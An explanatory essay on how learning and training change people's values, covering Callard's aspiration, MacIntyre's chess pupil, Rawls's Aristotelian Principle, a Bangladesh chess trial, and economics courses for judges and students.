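People may lose pleasure in simple music because they like music best when it is neither too predictable nor too surprising. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* reports this pattern in two large samples of people who chose between melodies. As a listener learns a style, its melodies become more predictable, so a piece she found too strange can become enjoyable and one she enjoyed can become dull. Difficult music would therefore have more room to become enjoyable with practice.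 *Atonal Music*, a review of research on music without a key, suggests that repeated listening lets people anticipate some moments in a piece while other moments still surprise them pleasantly.

### A student who wants to value music

The listeners in these experiments had agreed to hear some melodies and press a key, but they hadn't chosen to change their tastes. The philosopher Agnes Callard writes about people who do try to change what they care about, and one of her main examples is learning to appreciate classical music.

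Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) describes Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He enrols in a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He isn't trying to relax after work or look sophisticated, and the concerts take time and money away from things he already cares about. If asked why he was doing it, he could mention the intrinsic value of music, but the answer would sound hollow because he does not yet appreciate that value.

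Callard uses "valuing" to mean more than believing that something is good. She believes that opera is valuable, but her friends would be astonished if she travelled to Germany to hear one. Her mother makes such a trip because opera matters to her. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard says that a person who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and feels that all of this is justified. A student who wants to value music therefore wants to change her beliefs, feelings and motives together.

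Callard develops the example in her book *Aspiration* by comparing two students in the same music class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names them Brad and Jane. Both would like a good grade. Brad would be content to get one without understanding what is valuable about music, but Jane would refuse any method that didn't also help her appreciate music. In a version of Chapman and Gneezy's button test where the button delivered an A without the course, Brad would press it and Jane would keep going to class.

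Jane doesn't love music yet, so she sometimes needs tricks to keep listening that a person who already loved it would not need. She forces herself through a symphony, promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, or imagines walking into a concert hall as someone who belongs there.

### Proleptic reasons

Callard calls Jane's reason for listening a proleptic reason, meaning a reason to pursue a value that a person knows she does not yet fully grasp. It draws partly on things that already appeal to Jane, such as the grade and the chocolate. These get her to listen to tonight's symphony when the music alone isn't enough.

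It also draws on the value she hopes to grasp. She can name this value but say little about it, yet it is why she would turn down an easy A and why she listens to the slow movement instead of reading a summary of it.

Jane also knows that she is missing something. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) describes a person with a proleptic reason as aware of a defect in her own appreciation and feeling a need to improve. When the slow movement bores Jane, she suspects a fault in her listening and plays the movement again, whereas Brad can take his boredom as a sign that the music is dull.

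Callard holds that Jane has one reason with two "faces", not one reason to get a grade and another to hear music. If Jane said she was listening because music is valuable, she would be claiming to love music more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would be describing Brad. Callard argues that giving both reasons would not help, because together they would describe a music lover who for some odd reason was taking a beginners' class.

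She also argues that Jane's present desire for music can't explain her effort to deepen that desire. A weak desire to hear music gives a person a reason to hear a little music, which satisfies the desire, but it doesn't give her a reason to make herself want more.

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He made himself run, and as it became easier he noticed things he had not expected to enjoy, such as holding to a course despite the pain. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough reason to run at every stage, and he gained more reasons as he improved. Katsafanas sees no need to explain the change by a single desire that somehow strengthens itself, because several desires bear on almost anything a person does.

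He also says that ordinary reasons can combine without simply adding up. A good tennis player wants to win and also wants a strong opponent. If he only wanted to win, he could play children, and if he only wanted difficulty, he could play with rocks in his socks. The two wants shape each other, but nobody thinks they make up a special kind of reason.

Katsafanas also doesn't think it matters much that Jane can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, because people often understand their own goals poorly. Someone may argue with a friend about who was at fault without noticing that he is jealous of her, but he is still acting for a reason. Jane can say that people she respects love music and that she would like to understand why, which seems a good reason to take a class.

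Katsafanas's objections are strong against the claim that Jane's reason is of a new kind, but they don't undermine most of the example. Jane wants her own values to change, knows roughly in which direction, and relies on other motives to keep going until they do. These facts can help a teacher judge whether it is acceptable to change what Jane wants, without having to decide how many reasons Jane has.

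### Whether the student wants music or wants to be a music lover

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects instead that the students Callard describes never seem to want the thing they are pursuing. Jane has to bribe herself with chocolate and reproaches herself for not enjoying the concert, but nothing in the description suggests that any piece of music has ever attracted her.

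Wolfson offers two versions of the student that are more believable. In the first, an earlier experience has already drawn her in. She may have heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, or read a critic who clearly heard more in a performance than she did. She takes the class to find out what she is missing. When her enthusiasm fades, she can remind herself of what first interested her, and if she can't recover the interest, she may reasonably drop out. The partial understanding she already has is enough to explain what she does. In Wolfson's view, Callard pays too little attention to this understanding and replaces it with a placeholder for one the student will gain later.

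Wolfson's second version is closer to Callard's text. This student believes that music is valuable, but she takes little pleasure in it and feels guilty about that. Her motive is mainly dissatisfaction with herself. Wolfson remarks that she cares so little about music that she might as well take up stamp collecting or snail racing. He says that he has taken up subjects for this reason himself, and sometimes realised partway through that he did not care about them at all.

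In the terms used for wine, the student in Wolfson's first version has a weak liking for music that she wants to strengthen. The student in his second version believes that music is good and has a meta-preference, a wish to be someone who prefers it. Like the rosé drinker who wishes she liked Riesling, she risks persuading herself that her preference has changed when it hasn't.

The music experiments make the first version easy to believe. In the studies by Kathios and colleagues, people came to like some Bohlen–Pierce melodies slightly more within half an hour, without having decided to. A student could easily pick up a slight interest this way, for example from a flatmate's records, before she thought of taking a class.

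Callard also claims that an aspiring music lover has to divide her attention between the music and whether she is listening to it properly. Wolfson thinks this misdescribes what it is like to become absorbed in something. If Callard is right, the student might dull her response to a symphony by checking her own appreciation, just as people's responses to pictures seemed to dull when they applied what they had learned in a photography course.

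### Self-cultivation and aspiration

People often change themselves for the sake of something they already care about. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, who always served her dishes with meat. She cared about being a good guest and came to think refusing the food was inhospitable. So she began to eat meat and even tried to enjoy it, because she thought a good guest enjoys what she is offered. Her eating habits changed, and perhaps her tastes did too, but she valued hospitality throughout. Callard calls this self-cultivation. A self-cultivator can see in advance what she will gain, because she already has the value that the change serves.

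Callard uses "aspiration" for the attempt to acquire a new value for its own sake. In her early twenties she began a doctorate in classics at Berkeley. If asked what she hoped to get out of it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She was trying to come to like classics, rather than trying it out as one might a new flavour of ice cream. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and gradually began to see what was valuable in the work.

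Two people who attend the same symphony every Friday can look alike from outside but have different kinds of reasons for going. One wants to be able to talk to her father-in-law, a cellist, and knows what she will gain if she learns to enjoy the concerts. Her terminal goal stays the same, and her new liking for music serves it. The other suspects that there is something in the music worth caring about, and is trying to gain a terminal goal by finding it.

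Many philosophers find the second kind of change hard to justify, because the reasons for it seem to belong to a person who doesn't exist yet. Callard cites Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued that anyone deciding whether to have a child or emigrate has to choose between the reasons of the person she is and those of the person she would become, and that favouring either would be arbitrary. L. A. Paul has suggested that a person might decide rationally if she had a higher-order preference for gaining new preferences. Callard replies that this preference is too general, because it would support emigrating as much as having a child. Someone who only wanted new preferences would also have no reason to choose music over snail racing.

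A sceptic can still say that self-cultivation and aspiration differ only in degree. Callard had some appreciation of classics before she went to Berkeley, and that may explain her later progress just as her concern for hospitality explains her eating meat. Callard answers that such an appreciation supports a person only as the mud of a swamp does, whereas a self-cultivator starts from firm ground. She admits that the metaphor won't persuade a determined sceptic.

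Katsafanas's running shows why the line between self-cultivation and aspiration is hard to draw. He began as a self-cultivator, running for the fresh air and the challenge, which he already valued. But he also tried to enjoy running itself, and by the end he valued it for its own sake. The skier discussed earlier is further from aspiration, since she asked only to be able to turn and stop. A student's answer on the first day about how she hopes the course will change her is therefore better evidence of aspiration than anything she does on the last day.

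### When a change is the learner's own work

Callard claims that aspiration is something a person does rather than something that happens to her. Her test, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is whether the person changes because of what she takes to be a reason for being in the new condition. A woman who practises a new accent because she thinks it sounds sophisticated meets this test, but a woman who loses her old accent over several years abroad, without noticing, does not.

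Music students pass this test if they are trying to appreciate music because they believe there is something in it to appreciate. They still depend heavily on their teachers, so Callard has to explain how a teacher can help create a new value in a student without being the one who changes the student. Callard does this by rejecting two models of college teaching.

In the parental model, the teacher knows what is good for the student and arranges for her to acquire it. The student may work hard out of trust, compulsion, enjoyment or the hope of a reward, but she doesn't need to know what the work is for. Callard thinks this suits young children but is disrespectful to adults. In the consumer model, the student knows what she wants and pays the college to supply it. This gives her control, but it assumes she already understands the value of what she is buying, and Callard says students go to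 college partly to gain that understanding. In her view, a good teacher of art history or physics tries to help students learn to want something.

Callard openly rejects the idea that a teacher should supply abilities and leave desires as they are. In her account, the teacher doesn't take over because the student decides what the subject will mean in her own life. Her example is her own best teacher, who listened closely to students and often replied only, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, thinking she had nothing left to say, and then find more to say. The teacher drew out more of her thinking without telling her what to conclude.

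This attractive picture of teaching depends on the teacher's restraint. Callard herself says that aspirants are needy and vulnerable to other people's opinions of whether they are getting it right. Jane knows that her grasp of music is defective, which makes her willing to learn but also easy to mislead. She has already decided to distrust her boredom, so if her teacher insists that a dull piece is a masterpiece, she is likely to blame her ears, perhaps for years.

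Wolfson questions where the change begins, since nobody can decide to find a piece of music intriguing. Whether a student does depends on what she happens to hear. Callard concedes, in a passage Wolfson quotes from *Aspiration*, that the process starts before the aspirant has any control over it. The student's own work is then whether she follows up her interest, how she practises and when she gives up. That is a smaller achievement than creating a new self, but it still distinguishes her from the people in the listening experiments, who came to like what they heard more while they were waiting to press a key.

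Practice doesn't guarantee that Jane will come to care about music. She could finish the course able to follow a fugue and still have to bribe herself to listen to one, like the listeners who learned the Bohlen–Pierce melodies but tired of them. Callard accepts that an aspirant may fail.

Suppose Jane succeeds, and Brad, who enrolled only for the grade, comes to love music as well. By the following winter, they both go to a concert every week and have given up other things to pay for the tickets. They would rate music the same way in a laboratory, and neither would press a button that delivered the grade without the music. The same class has changed their beliefs, likings and terminal goals in the same way.

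Jane took the class because she wanted to care about music more than she did, though she could not have fully described what she wanted when she enrolled. Brad wanted help with an exam. Callard briefly discusses changes that a person foresees without intending, such as becoming cynical in a job that she takes for the good she can do there. She accepts the change for the sake of her goal, so it is in a sense a response to her reasons. If Brad had known that the course turned many students into concert-goers and had taken it anyway, he could be said to have accepted the risk. If he never considered the possibility, coming to love music is more like losing an accent while living abroad.

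Brad may be delighted that he now cares about music, but he never gave his teacher permission to try to change him in this way. If she had raised his mark and left him as indifferent to music as before, he would have had everything he came for. Jane would have had good reason to feel that the course had failed if it had done the same for her.

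## Learning to play chess

Brad's music teacher may never have meant to change what he cared about, but MacIntyre (1981), in *After Virtue*, describes a chess teacher who does intend such a change in his pupil. She is a highly intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn chess but badly wants candy and has little chance of getting any. The teacher offers her 50 cents' worth of candy for playing with him once a week, and another 50 cents' worth if she wins. He also tells her he will always play so that winning is difficult but not impossible.

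The child plays to win, but as long as candy is her only reason for playing, she has no reason not to cheat. If her teacher goes to answer the door, she can move her bishop to a better square and still collect the extra candy. MacIntyre hopes that in time she will find other reasons to play, in the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that belong to chess. She would then want to play as well as the game allows, and moving the bishop would keep her from doing so. MacIntyre says that if she cheated then, she would be defeating herself, not her teacher.

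The unguarded board tests a child's motive, rather like Chapman and Gneezy's button, but only roughly. A child who is bored by chess may still leave the pieces alone because she thinks cheating is wrong. Another may have lost interest in the candy but come to love beating adults, which gives her as much reason to cheat as before. Some players, though, want to win only for the sake of the struggle and wouldn't want a stolen victory. A better test might be to give the child a dollar's worth of candy every week whether she plays or not, and see if she still sets up the board.

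### Goods that only players can judge

MacIntyre calls the candy an external good. Social circumstances happen to attach such goods to chess, and there are always other ways to get them. The child could earn candy by washing the car, and an adult who wants a champion's money or status could look for them in banking. Internal goods come only from playing chess or another game of that specific kind.

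These goods are hard to describe without referring to chess. MacIntyre admits that he has to use phrases like "a certain highly particular kind of" skill, and that being more exact requires examples from the game. He also holds that people can recognise internal goods only by taking part, and that those who haven't are incompetent to judge them.

In a smothered mate, for example, a player gives up her queen, the strongest piece, to lure an enemy rook onto the king's last free square. Her knight then gives checkmate, and the king cannot move because its own pieces surround it. Someone who has just read the rules can confirm that the moves were legal and the game is over, but a player who has spent months protecting her queen also knows how strange it feels to give it away, and can enjoy how neatly the trick works.

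Outsiders can still take players' word that chess is worth playing, much as Callard believed that opera is valuable without wanting to travel to hear it. But if MacIntyre is right, outsiders cannot check this for themselves, and most of the people qualified to judge will already have come to value chess. People who played seriously for years and then gave it up may be the best judges, because they have the necessary experience and less reason to praise the game.

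A beginner has to trust other people's judgement for a long time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* points out that a newcomer cannot become a grandmaster by declaring herself one. She depends on stronger players, and increasingly on machines, to learn which of her moves were good. The entry adds that one person's gain in an external good usually leaves less for everyone else, whereas a well-played game can benefit the loser and anyone who later studies it.

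A child who began playing chess for candy might come to want the life of a chess player as well as good games, and arrange her schooling and friendships around tournaments. *Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post, notes that MacIntyre also used the example of portrait painting, whose internal goods include both excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

### Whether the teacher may bribe the child

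The child agreed to trade some of her time for candy. Her teacher hoped she would come to want chess for its own sake, which she had not agreed to.

The teacher had few other ways to begin than with something the child already wanted, because nobody can explain the internal goods of chess to a child who has never played. Jane, the student in Callard's example, used chocolate in the same way to get herself through a symphony. Unlike the child, though, Jane bribed herself and knew what the bribe was for.

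The teacher was honest about the terms of his offer. The child knew what she would receive and that he would play below his full strength, and she could stop whenever she liked and lose only the candy. If his plan works, he will have less influence over her, because she will be able to enjoy chess with anyone.

MacIntyre's account of moral education also gives the teacher some support. Following Aristotle, MacIntyre says that a virtuous person acts "from inclination formed by the cultivation of the virtues", so educators have to shape what their pupils feel and want. People without this training have no way to decide which desires to encourage and which to restrain. A teacher who refused to influence the seven-year-old's desires would leave her with a craving for candy, which she did not choose after careful thought either.

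This argument is stronger for honesty than for chess, because a child can do well without chess. MacIntyre thinks practices such as chess require honesty, justice and courage, so learning the game properly might improve the child's character. But the candy initially gave her a reason to be dishonest, and she may learn to cheat long before she learns to love the game.

The main objection is that the offer works because the child badly wants candy and can hardly get any. An adult who controls the supply of something a child craves can persuade her to do almost anything, so her agreement is poor evidence that it is good for her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre himself complains that people in modern societies treat one another as means to their own ends and no longer distinguish manipulative relationships from other kinds. By this standard, the teacher is using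 the child if he wants an opponent, but not if he wants her to gain what chess can give her, even though he makes the same offer in both cases.

The answer is less clear if manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. The candy gives the child a reason to play, and she reasons from it correctly. But she never considers whether to become someone who cares about chess, because nobody has raised the question with her.

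If she still plays chess at 17, she will probably say she is glad she learned, but she will be judging by the taste her teacher gave her. Someone whose uncle had taught her to love slot machines might be glad too, so the chess player's answer would not settle the matter.

A better defence is that the teacher could tell the child what he hopes for without spoiling his plan. "You might end up liking this" is unlikely to put a seven-year-old off the candy or the chess. If he tells her this and her parents agree, the bribe seems acceptable for a game she can give up at any time, though it would be much harder to defend for something she could not easily leave.

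### Rawls's Aristotelian Principle

MacIntyre only hopes that the child will come to care about chess. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives a reason to expect it. His Aristotelian Principle is that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as an ability becomes more developed or more complex. Rawls says, for example, that someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess, and that someone who can do both arithmetic and algebra would rather study algebra.

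Rawls suggests that complex activities are more enjoyable because they offer variety, surprise and chances to be inventive. They also leave room for personal style, as when grandmasters become known for their own ways of playing. He doesn't insist on this explanation, because his theory depends only on people's tendency to enjoy complex activities more.

He describes the Principle as a psychological law about how desires change. As a person trains an ability, she comes to prefer the more complex things she can now do, and the simpler things she used to enjoy no longer interest her enough. She puts up with the strain of practice because earlier successes have led her to expect greater enjoyment later. People also enjoy watching others use well-trained abilities, which makes them want to do the same. A child who watched her older sister win a tournament might therefore ask for lessons without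 being offered candy.

To make the idea more precise, Rawls arranges activities in chains. Each activity in a chain uses all the skills of the one before it and some others, and people tend to move up whatever chains they started on. Algebra fits this definition because it includes arithmetic. Chess does not really include checkers, because a checkers player has to capture whenever she can, and a good one learns to use this rule to force her opponent's moves. Rawls accepts that his definition can't rank every pair of activities, and relies on an intuitive notion of complexity for the rest.

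He also places several limits on the Principle:

- It describes a tendency, which fear of failure or other inclinations can outweigh.
- Learning gets harder as a person improves. She stops when the extra enjoyment no longer makes up for the extra strain, and people with less talent tend to stop sooner.
- Time is short. Most people are content to tie their shoelaces in the ordinary way, though a prisoner might make an elaborate routine of it.
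- The Principle does not predict which activities a person will take up.
- It may be false of some people. Rawls imagines a skilled mathematician whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and concludes that counting grass really would be good for him.

The phrase "other things being equal" makes the Principle difficult to test. If a chess master spends his evenings playing checkers, a defender can say the master is tired or likes the company. Rawls supports the Principle with everyday observation, the play of children and animals, and a suggestion that natural selection favoured creatures that fit it, but he offers no experimental evidence. The research on wine and films, in which people wrote less emotionally as they gained expertise, also poses a problem for the Principle, unless enjoyment can grow while strong emotion fades.

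Even a weak version of the Principle would matter to teachers. If people come to want whatever they get good at, a teacher who tries only to improve a pupil's chess will usually also change what the pupil wants, whether or not the teacher offers candy. And since the Principle does not determine which skills a person develops, whoever chooses the lessons has considerable influence over what the pupil ends up wanting.

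### Chess lessons in Bangladesh

Islam, Lee and Nicholas (2019), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*, describe a randomised trial with children who, like MacIntyre's pupil, had not asked to learn chess. They randomly selected 16 primary schools in rural Bangladesh and gave chess lessons to the fifth-grade pupils in eight of them. The pupils were about ten years old and hardly any knew the game. Only one child correctly answered all three questions about its rules.

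Two experienced coaches, one of them a former national champion, taught chess for two hours a day on 12 days over three weeks in early 2016. The pupils practised for half an hour after each lesson, for a total of about 30 hours. All 248 pupils who gave feedback said they liked chess. Nine to ten months later, 94% of the pupils surveyed had played with a classmate in the previous week.

Islam and colleagues mention no payment for playing, so these children seem to have done what MacIntyre hoped his pupil would do. It is less certain that they had come to value the internal goods of chess. The researchers left the chess sets at the schools, in villages where children had few other games. Some pupils may have played because their friends wanted an opponent, and some may have praised the lessons out of politeness.

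The researchers also measured how willing the pupils were to take risks. At the follow-up, each child went alone into a room and chose one of six options. A coin toss then decided how many tokens she received, which she could exchange for small prizes.

| Option | Tokens for heads | Tokens for tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 2 | 6.5 |
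| 5 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

Pupils at the schools without chess chose option 2.65 on average, while those at the chess schools chose about 4.4, a difference of 1.75 options. The chess pupils' gambles therefore paid nearly one token more on average, but about five more tokens depended on the coin. The day after the course, in a similar task with five options and stationery as prizes, the difference had been only 0.3 of an option, which could easily have been chance.

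The gap between the two groups later widened, and nearly half of that change came from the pupils without chess lessons, who became more cautious. Option 1 keeps all the guaranteed tokens safe and the last option risks all of them, so the average choice corresponds to a share of tokens at risk. Between the end of the course and the follow-up, this share fell from about 46% to 33% among pupils without lessons and rose from about 54% to 68% among chess pupils.

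Islam and colleagues note that people often become more averse to risk as they get older, though the change of prizes may also have affected the choices. J-PAL's *Chess Training and Skills Development for Primary School Students in Bangladesh*, which summarizes the version published in 2021, suggests that chess may have weakened or even reversed this trend.

The researchers tested more than 20 outcomes, and with that many tests, about one is likely to look significant at the 5% level by chance. They therefore applied a correction that limits the expected proportion of false positives. The follow-up lottery result remained significant. Maths grades in a national exam rose by about 0.7 of a point on a five-point scale, but this increase was not significant after the correction. The lessons had no detectable effect on patience, creativity or attention.

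Many children were also missing from the final results. Islam and colleagues had complete background information on 569 children, but their main analysis included only 450 of them for the first lottery and 381 for the second. Some had left school or failed to move up to fifth grade before the lessons began, and others were absent on the day. Serious bias is less likely because the losses were about equal in the two groups and the children who remained had similar family backgrounds, but the missing children may still have differed in ways that nobody measured. With only eight schools in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain, and other researchers would need to repeat the trial before anyone relied on the result.

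### Why a pupil might choose the riskier option

Suppose a girl who would once have taken the five guaranteed tokens now chooses option 6, which pays 15 tokens or nothing. Chess may have reduced her dislike of risk, or it may have helped her understand the gamble. A simple calculation shows how either change could lead to the same choice. It treats the value of an option to her as the average payment she expects, minus an amount for her dislike of the uncertainty.

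Chess may have changed her desires by making her mind risk less, while her beliefs stayed the same. If so, she knew from the start that a half chance of 15 tokens averages 7.5, but the risk of leaving with nothing bothered her as much as losing three tokens. The gamble was therefore worth 4.5 tokens to her, and she took the five instead. After months of losing games and starting again, the risk bothers her only as much as losing one token, so the gamble is worth 6.5 and she takes it.

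If chess improved her understanding, it changed her belief about the gamble but not her dislike of risk, which has always lowered the gamble's value to her by one token. Before she learned to play, she fixed on the zero in the tails column and felt that heads would come up only one time in three. She therefore expected five tokens from the gamble, valued it at four and took the guaranteed five. Chess taught her to consider both outcomes before deciding, so she now sees that the average is 7.5, values the gamble at 6.5 and takes it.

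Islam and colleagues checked that each child could read the table by asking how many tokens she would receive if she chose option 2 and the coin landed on tails. A child can find the answer, four, without comparing options or thinking about averages, so a correct answer does not show that she understood the gamble well enough to choose between the options.

Some evidence suggests that better understanding played a part. In other tasks, pupils chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Some chose inconsistently, such as by waiting for a modest increase but not for a bigger one. Chess pupils did this less often in both rounds, as one would expect if they were comparing the options more carefully. But the evidence is weak, because the result mostly disappeared after the correction for multiple tests.

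Islam and colleagues lean towards a change in habits and long-term behaviour, because the effect on risk appeared months after the lessons and most of the pupils were still playing. But understanding can also grow over hundreds of games. They also point out that players often sacrifice pieces to win, which is dangerous if they miscalculate. But a player who learns to make good sacrifices may have become bolder or better at calculating, so this does not show which explanation is right either. Months of competition may also have led the pupils to treat the lottery as a game and try to get the highest score.

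Researchers could learn more by explaining the lottery thoroughly to a random half of the pupils at both kinds of school. They could toss the coin 20 times for each option, let the children count the tokens, and ask them to predict the total for the next 20 tosses. If the non-chess pupils who got this explanation then chose much as the chess pupils did, the original gap was mainly due to a difference in understanding. If both groups predicted equally well and the chess pupils still took more risks, chess had probably made them mind risk less. Researchers could also offer a choice between five guaranteed tokens and a coin toss that paid either five or seven. A child who turned down the coin toss would almost certainly have misunderstood, since she could not lose by accepting it.

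The coaches taught forks, pins and checkmates, and the syllabus didn't cover lotteries. A coach who had promised parents not to change what their children wanted would have unknowingly broken that promise if the lessons made the pupils mind risk less, but not if they only helped the pupils understand the gamble better. Parents might have reason to welcome or oppose a change in how much their children mind risk. Islam and colleagues cite research that links risk aversion to worse decisions about jobs and investments, but also to fewer disciplinary problems and a better chance of finishing high school.

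## Professional training and the goals of professionals

Because the researchers in Bangladesh picked the chess schools at random, the children who took lessons were probably no bolder to begin with than the children who didn't. But people usually choose their profession. If economists care more about money than nurses do, their training may have made them that way, or economics may attract people who already care about money. Researchers call the second possibility selection.

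A profession also rewards people who adopt its aims. A trainee lawyer who stops talking about justice and starts talking about billable hours may have come to care about billable hours, or she may have learned that talking this way helps her become a partner. To show that training changed professionals' goals, researchers therefore have to rule out two other explanations: that these people were different before they trained, and that they are just responding to pay and promotion. Following the same people from before training until after it helps a good deal with the first problem but not the second, because the rewards usually arrive along with the training.

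### Judges who took a course in economics

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began running an economics course for United States federal judges. It lasted three weeks at first and later two. Classes started at nine in the morning and sometimes ended after ten at night. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the course covered topics such as supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the money. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

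The course taught law and economics, which analyses legal rules by their costs and incentives and treats efficiency as the main test of a good policy. For example, it holds that a factory owner should take any precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A $1,000 guard rail that prevents a 2% chance of a $100,000 injury is worth buying, because the expected loss is $2,000.

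Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated how the course affected judges' decisions. They matched attendance records with rulings from the circuit courts, which hear appeals, and with about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, which hold trials.

Ash and colleagues compared judges who all took the course, but in different years. They could not compare them with judges who never took it, because the two groups differed beforehand. Future attenders, for instance, already used more economic language in their opinions. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, and the organisers admitted them in order of application, so late applicants had to wait for another session. When a judge attended therefore depended partly on how quickly she applied. Older judges tended to attend earlier, but the party of the president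 who appointed a judge did not predict her year of attendance.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a judge votes against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 60% afterwards. Over the same years, a colleague on her court who is still waiting for a place goes from 40% to 44%. The first judge's votes rose by 20 percentage points and her colleague's by 4, so the estimated effect of the course is 16 points. Ash and colleagues did this for all the attending judges at once, using an equation that amounts to:

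decision = judge's usual level + level for that court in that year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + other influences

The judge's usual level accounts for her stable traits, such as temperament. The court's level in each year accounts for anything that affects all its judges, such as a new law. Courts assign most cases at random, so the trained judges should have received much the same cases as their colleagues. γ is the effect of the course if the judges' decisions would otherwise have changed in parallel, whichever year they attended.

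The waiting colleagues eventually took the course too, so this design is better at detecting effects in the first few years than at detecting lasting ones. It also can't show how the judges who never applied would have responded.

### Changes in rulings and sentences

The main estimates cover the five or six years on either side of the course. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors Ash and colleagues report.

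| Outcome | Change after the course | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | 0.36 standard deviations more | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 percentage points more | 3 to 29 |
| Prison sentences for convicted defendants | 6 points more | 1 to 12 |
| Prison sentences, non-drug crimes only | 8 points more | 2 to 14 |
| Prison sentences, drug crimes only | 5 points more | −5 to 15 |
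| Length of sentence | 20% longer | 0% to 43% |

Ash and colleagues measured economic language with software that scores how close an opinion's words are in meaning to terms such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". The increase was larger before 1987, when these ideas were newer to judges, at about half a standard deviation.

The result for votes against agencies is uncertain. In three of the four versions of the analysis, the judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. The shift disappears after small changes to the method, but Ash and colleagues cannot fully rule out that some judges enrolled because they were already becoming more conservative. The result also does not hold when the analysis gives equal weight to each vote instead of to each judge's year. According to the appendix, the average rate of votes against these agencies was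 87% across all judges. A judge who started at that rate could not have risen by 16 points, so either the effect came from judges who started well below it or the estimate is too high.

The sentencing estimates show no such shift before the course, and all 24 versions of the prison result are positive. However, the effect is statistically significant only for the first two years after attendance, and a stricter test, which allows for trends that speed up or slow down, can't rule out a false positive.

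Ash and colleagues also used a smaller set of appeals that legal researchers had labelled by hand as liberal or conservative. In labour and regulation cases, attending the course raised conservative votes by 30 points in the first few years, but by only 5 points, with a standard error of 7, when the analysis included all years. Votes in other cases hardly changed. This suggests that the judges did not become more conservative in general, though the sample is small. In an earlier draft, Ash and colleagues reported that trained judges favoured laxer enforcement of competition law. The claim is not in the published abstract, and most of the estimates in the later text are too noisy to support it.

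### Facts about consequences or a new standard

A judge who votes more often against the Environmental Protection Agency may have learned that its rules cost more than she thought, or she may have come to give cost more weight. The judges' own accounts of the course include examples of both. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he credited the course with teaching him that social goods have a price, which he had never thought through. He seems to have learned something about the cost of his social aims without giving them up.

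Grady Jolly, a circuit judge, wanted a way to decide cases in which the law is unclear. He said that judges in such cases tend to favour the party they sympathise with, and that the economics course gave him a principled basis for deciding instead. He seems to have gained a standard for judging consequences more than a fact about them, though he may always have wanted to be impartial and learned from economics how to do it.

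Trained judges used more economic concepts in their opinions, but no more statistical language, and possibly less. They seem to have acquired some general beliefs about how rules affect markets and a habit of asking about efficiency. If they had mainly learned to look for evidence about particular regulations, one might have expected them to discuss data more.

The harsher sentences are harder to explain as a lesson the judges learned, because the course did not emphasise criminal law. The judges may have picked up the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence, in which the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the police catch one burglar in four, an eight-year sentence deters as much as a certain two-year sentence, so a judge who wants to deter burglary has a reason to be severe. But economics also gives her reasons to be lenient, since prison costs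 taxpayers money and keeps prisoners from working. A judge who learned about all these consequences would still have to decide how much each one matters.

Friedman usually began his lectures by arguing for the legalisation of recreational drugs, and Ash and colleagues think this may explain why the course had a weaker effect on drug sentences. The ranges for drug and non-drug crimes overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

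The direction of the change probably depended on which economics the judges heard. George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists topics on which they could do little harm. Ash and colleagues mention an experiment in which a short video about the trade-off between redistribution and efficiency increased support for progressive taxes. So by choosing which costs to discuss, an economics teacher can move students towards or away from government intervention without saying anything false.

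The decisions that Ash and colleagues analysed can't show how much of the change came from new beliefs and how much from a new standard. Researchers could test this by giving judges, before and after a course, written cases that state all the costs and benefits. If the course only taught them about consequences, their decisions in these cases should stay the same.

### Economics students and self-interest

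Economics courses often assume that people pursue their own interests, and critics have long suspected that students come to behave as the theory assumes. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma played for real money. Two students each chose in private to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, she got $3 and the other got nothing. Each player earned a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other did, but the pair earned the most if both cooperated.

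Students met in groups of three, talked for a while and then played once with each of the other two. The researchers added a random amount to each payment so that nobody could work out what their partner had chosen. Economics majors defected 60% of the time and other students 39%. Allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game reduced the gap to about 17 percentage points.

One explanation is that economics students defect to protect themselves because they expect other people to be selfish. Frank and colleagues therefore asked a further 31 students in an economics course what they would do if they were certain their partner would cooperate. 58% said they would defect, compared with 34% of students outside economics. Economics students seem to have been both more suspicious and more willing to take advantage of a cooperative partner. But the difference almost vanished when players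 could promise to cooperate, even though no one would have known if they broke their promise. In that case, 29% of economics majors and 26% of the others defected.

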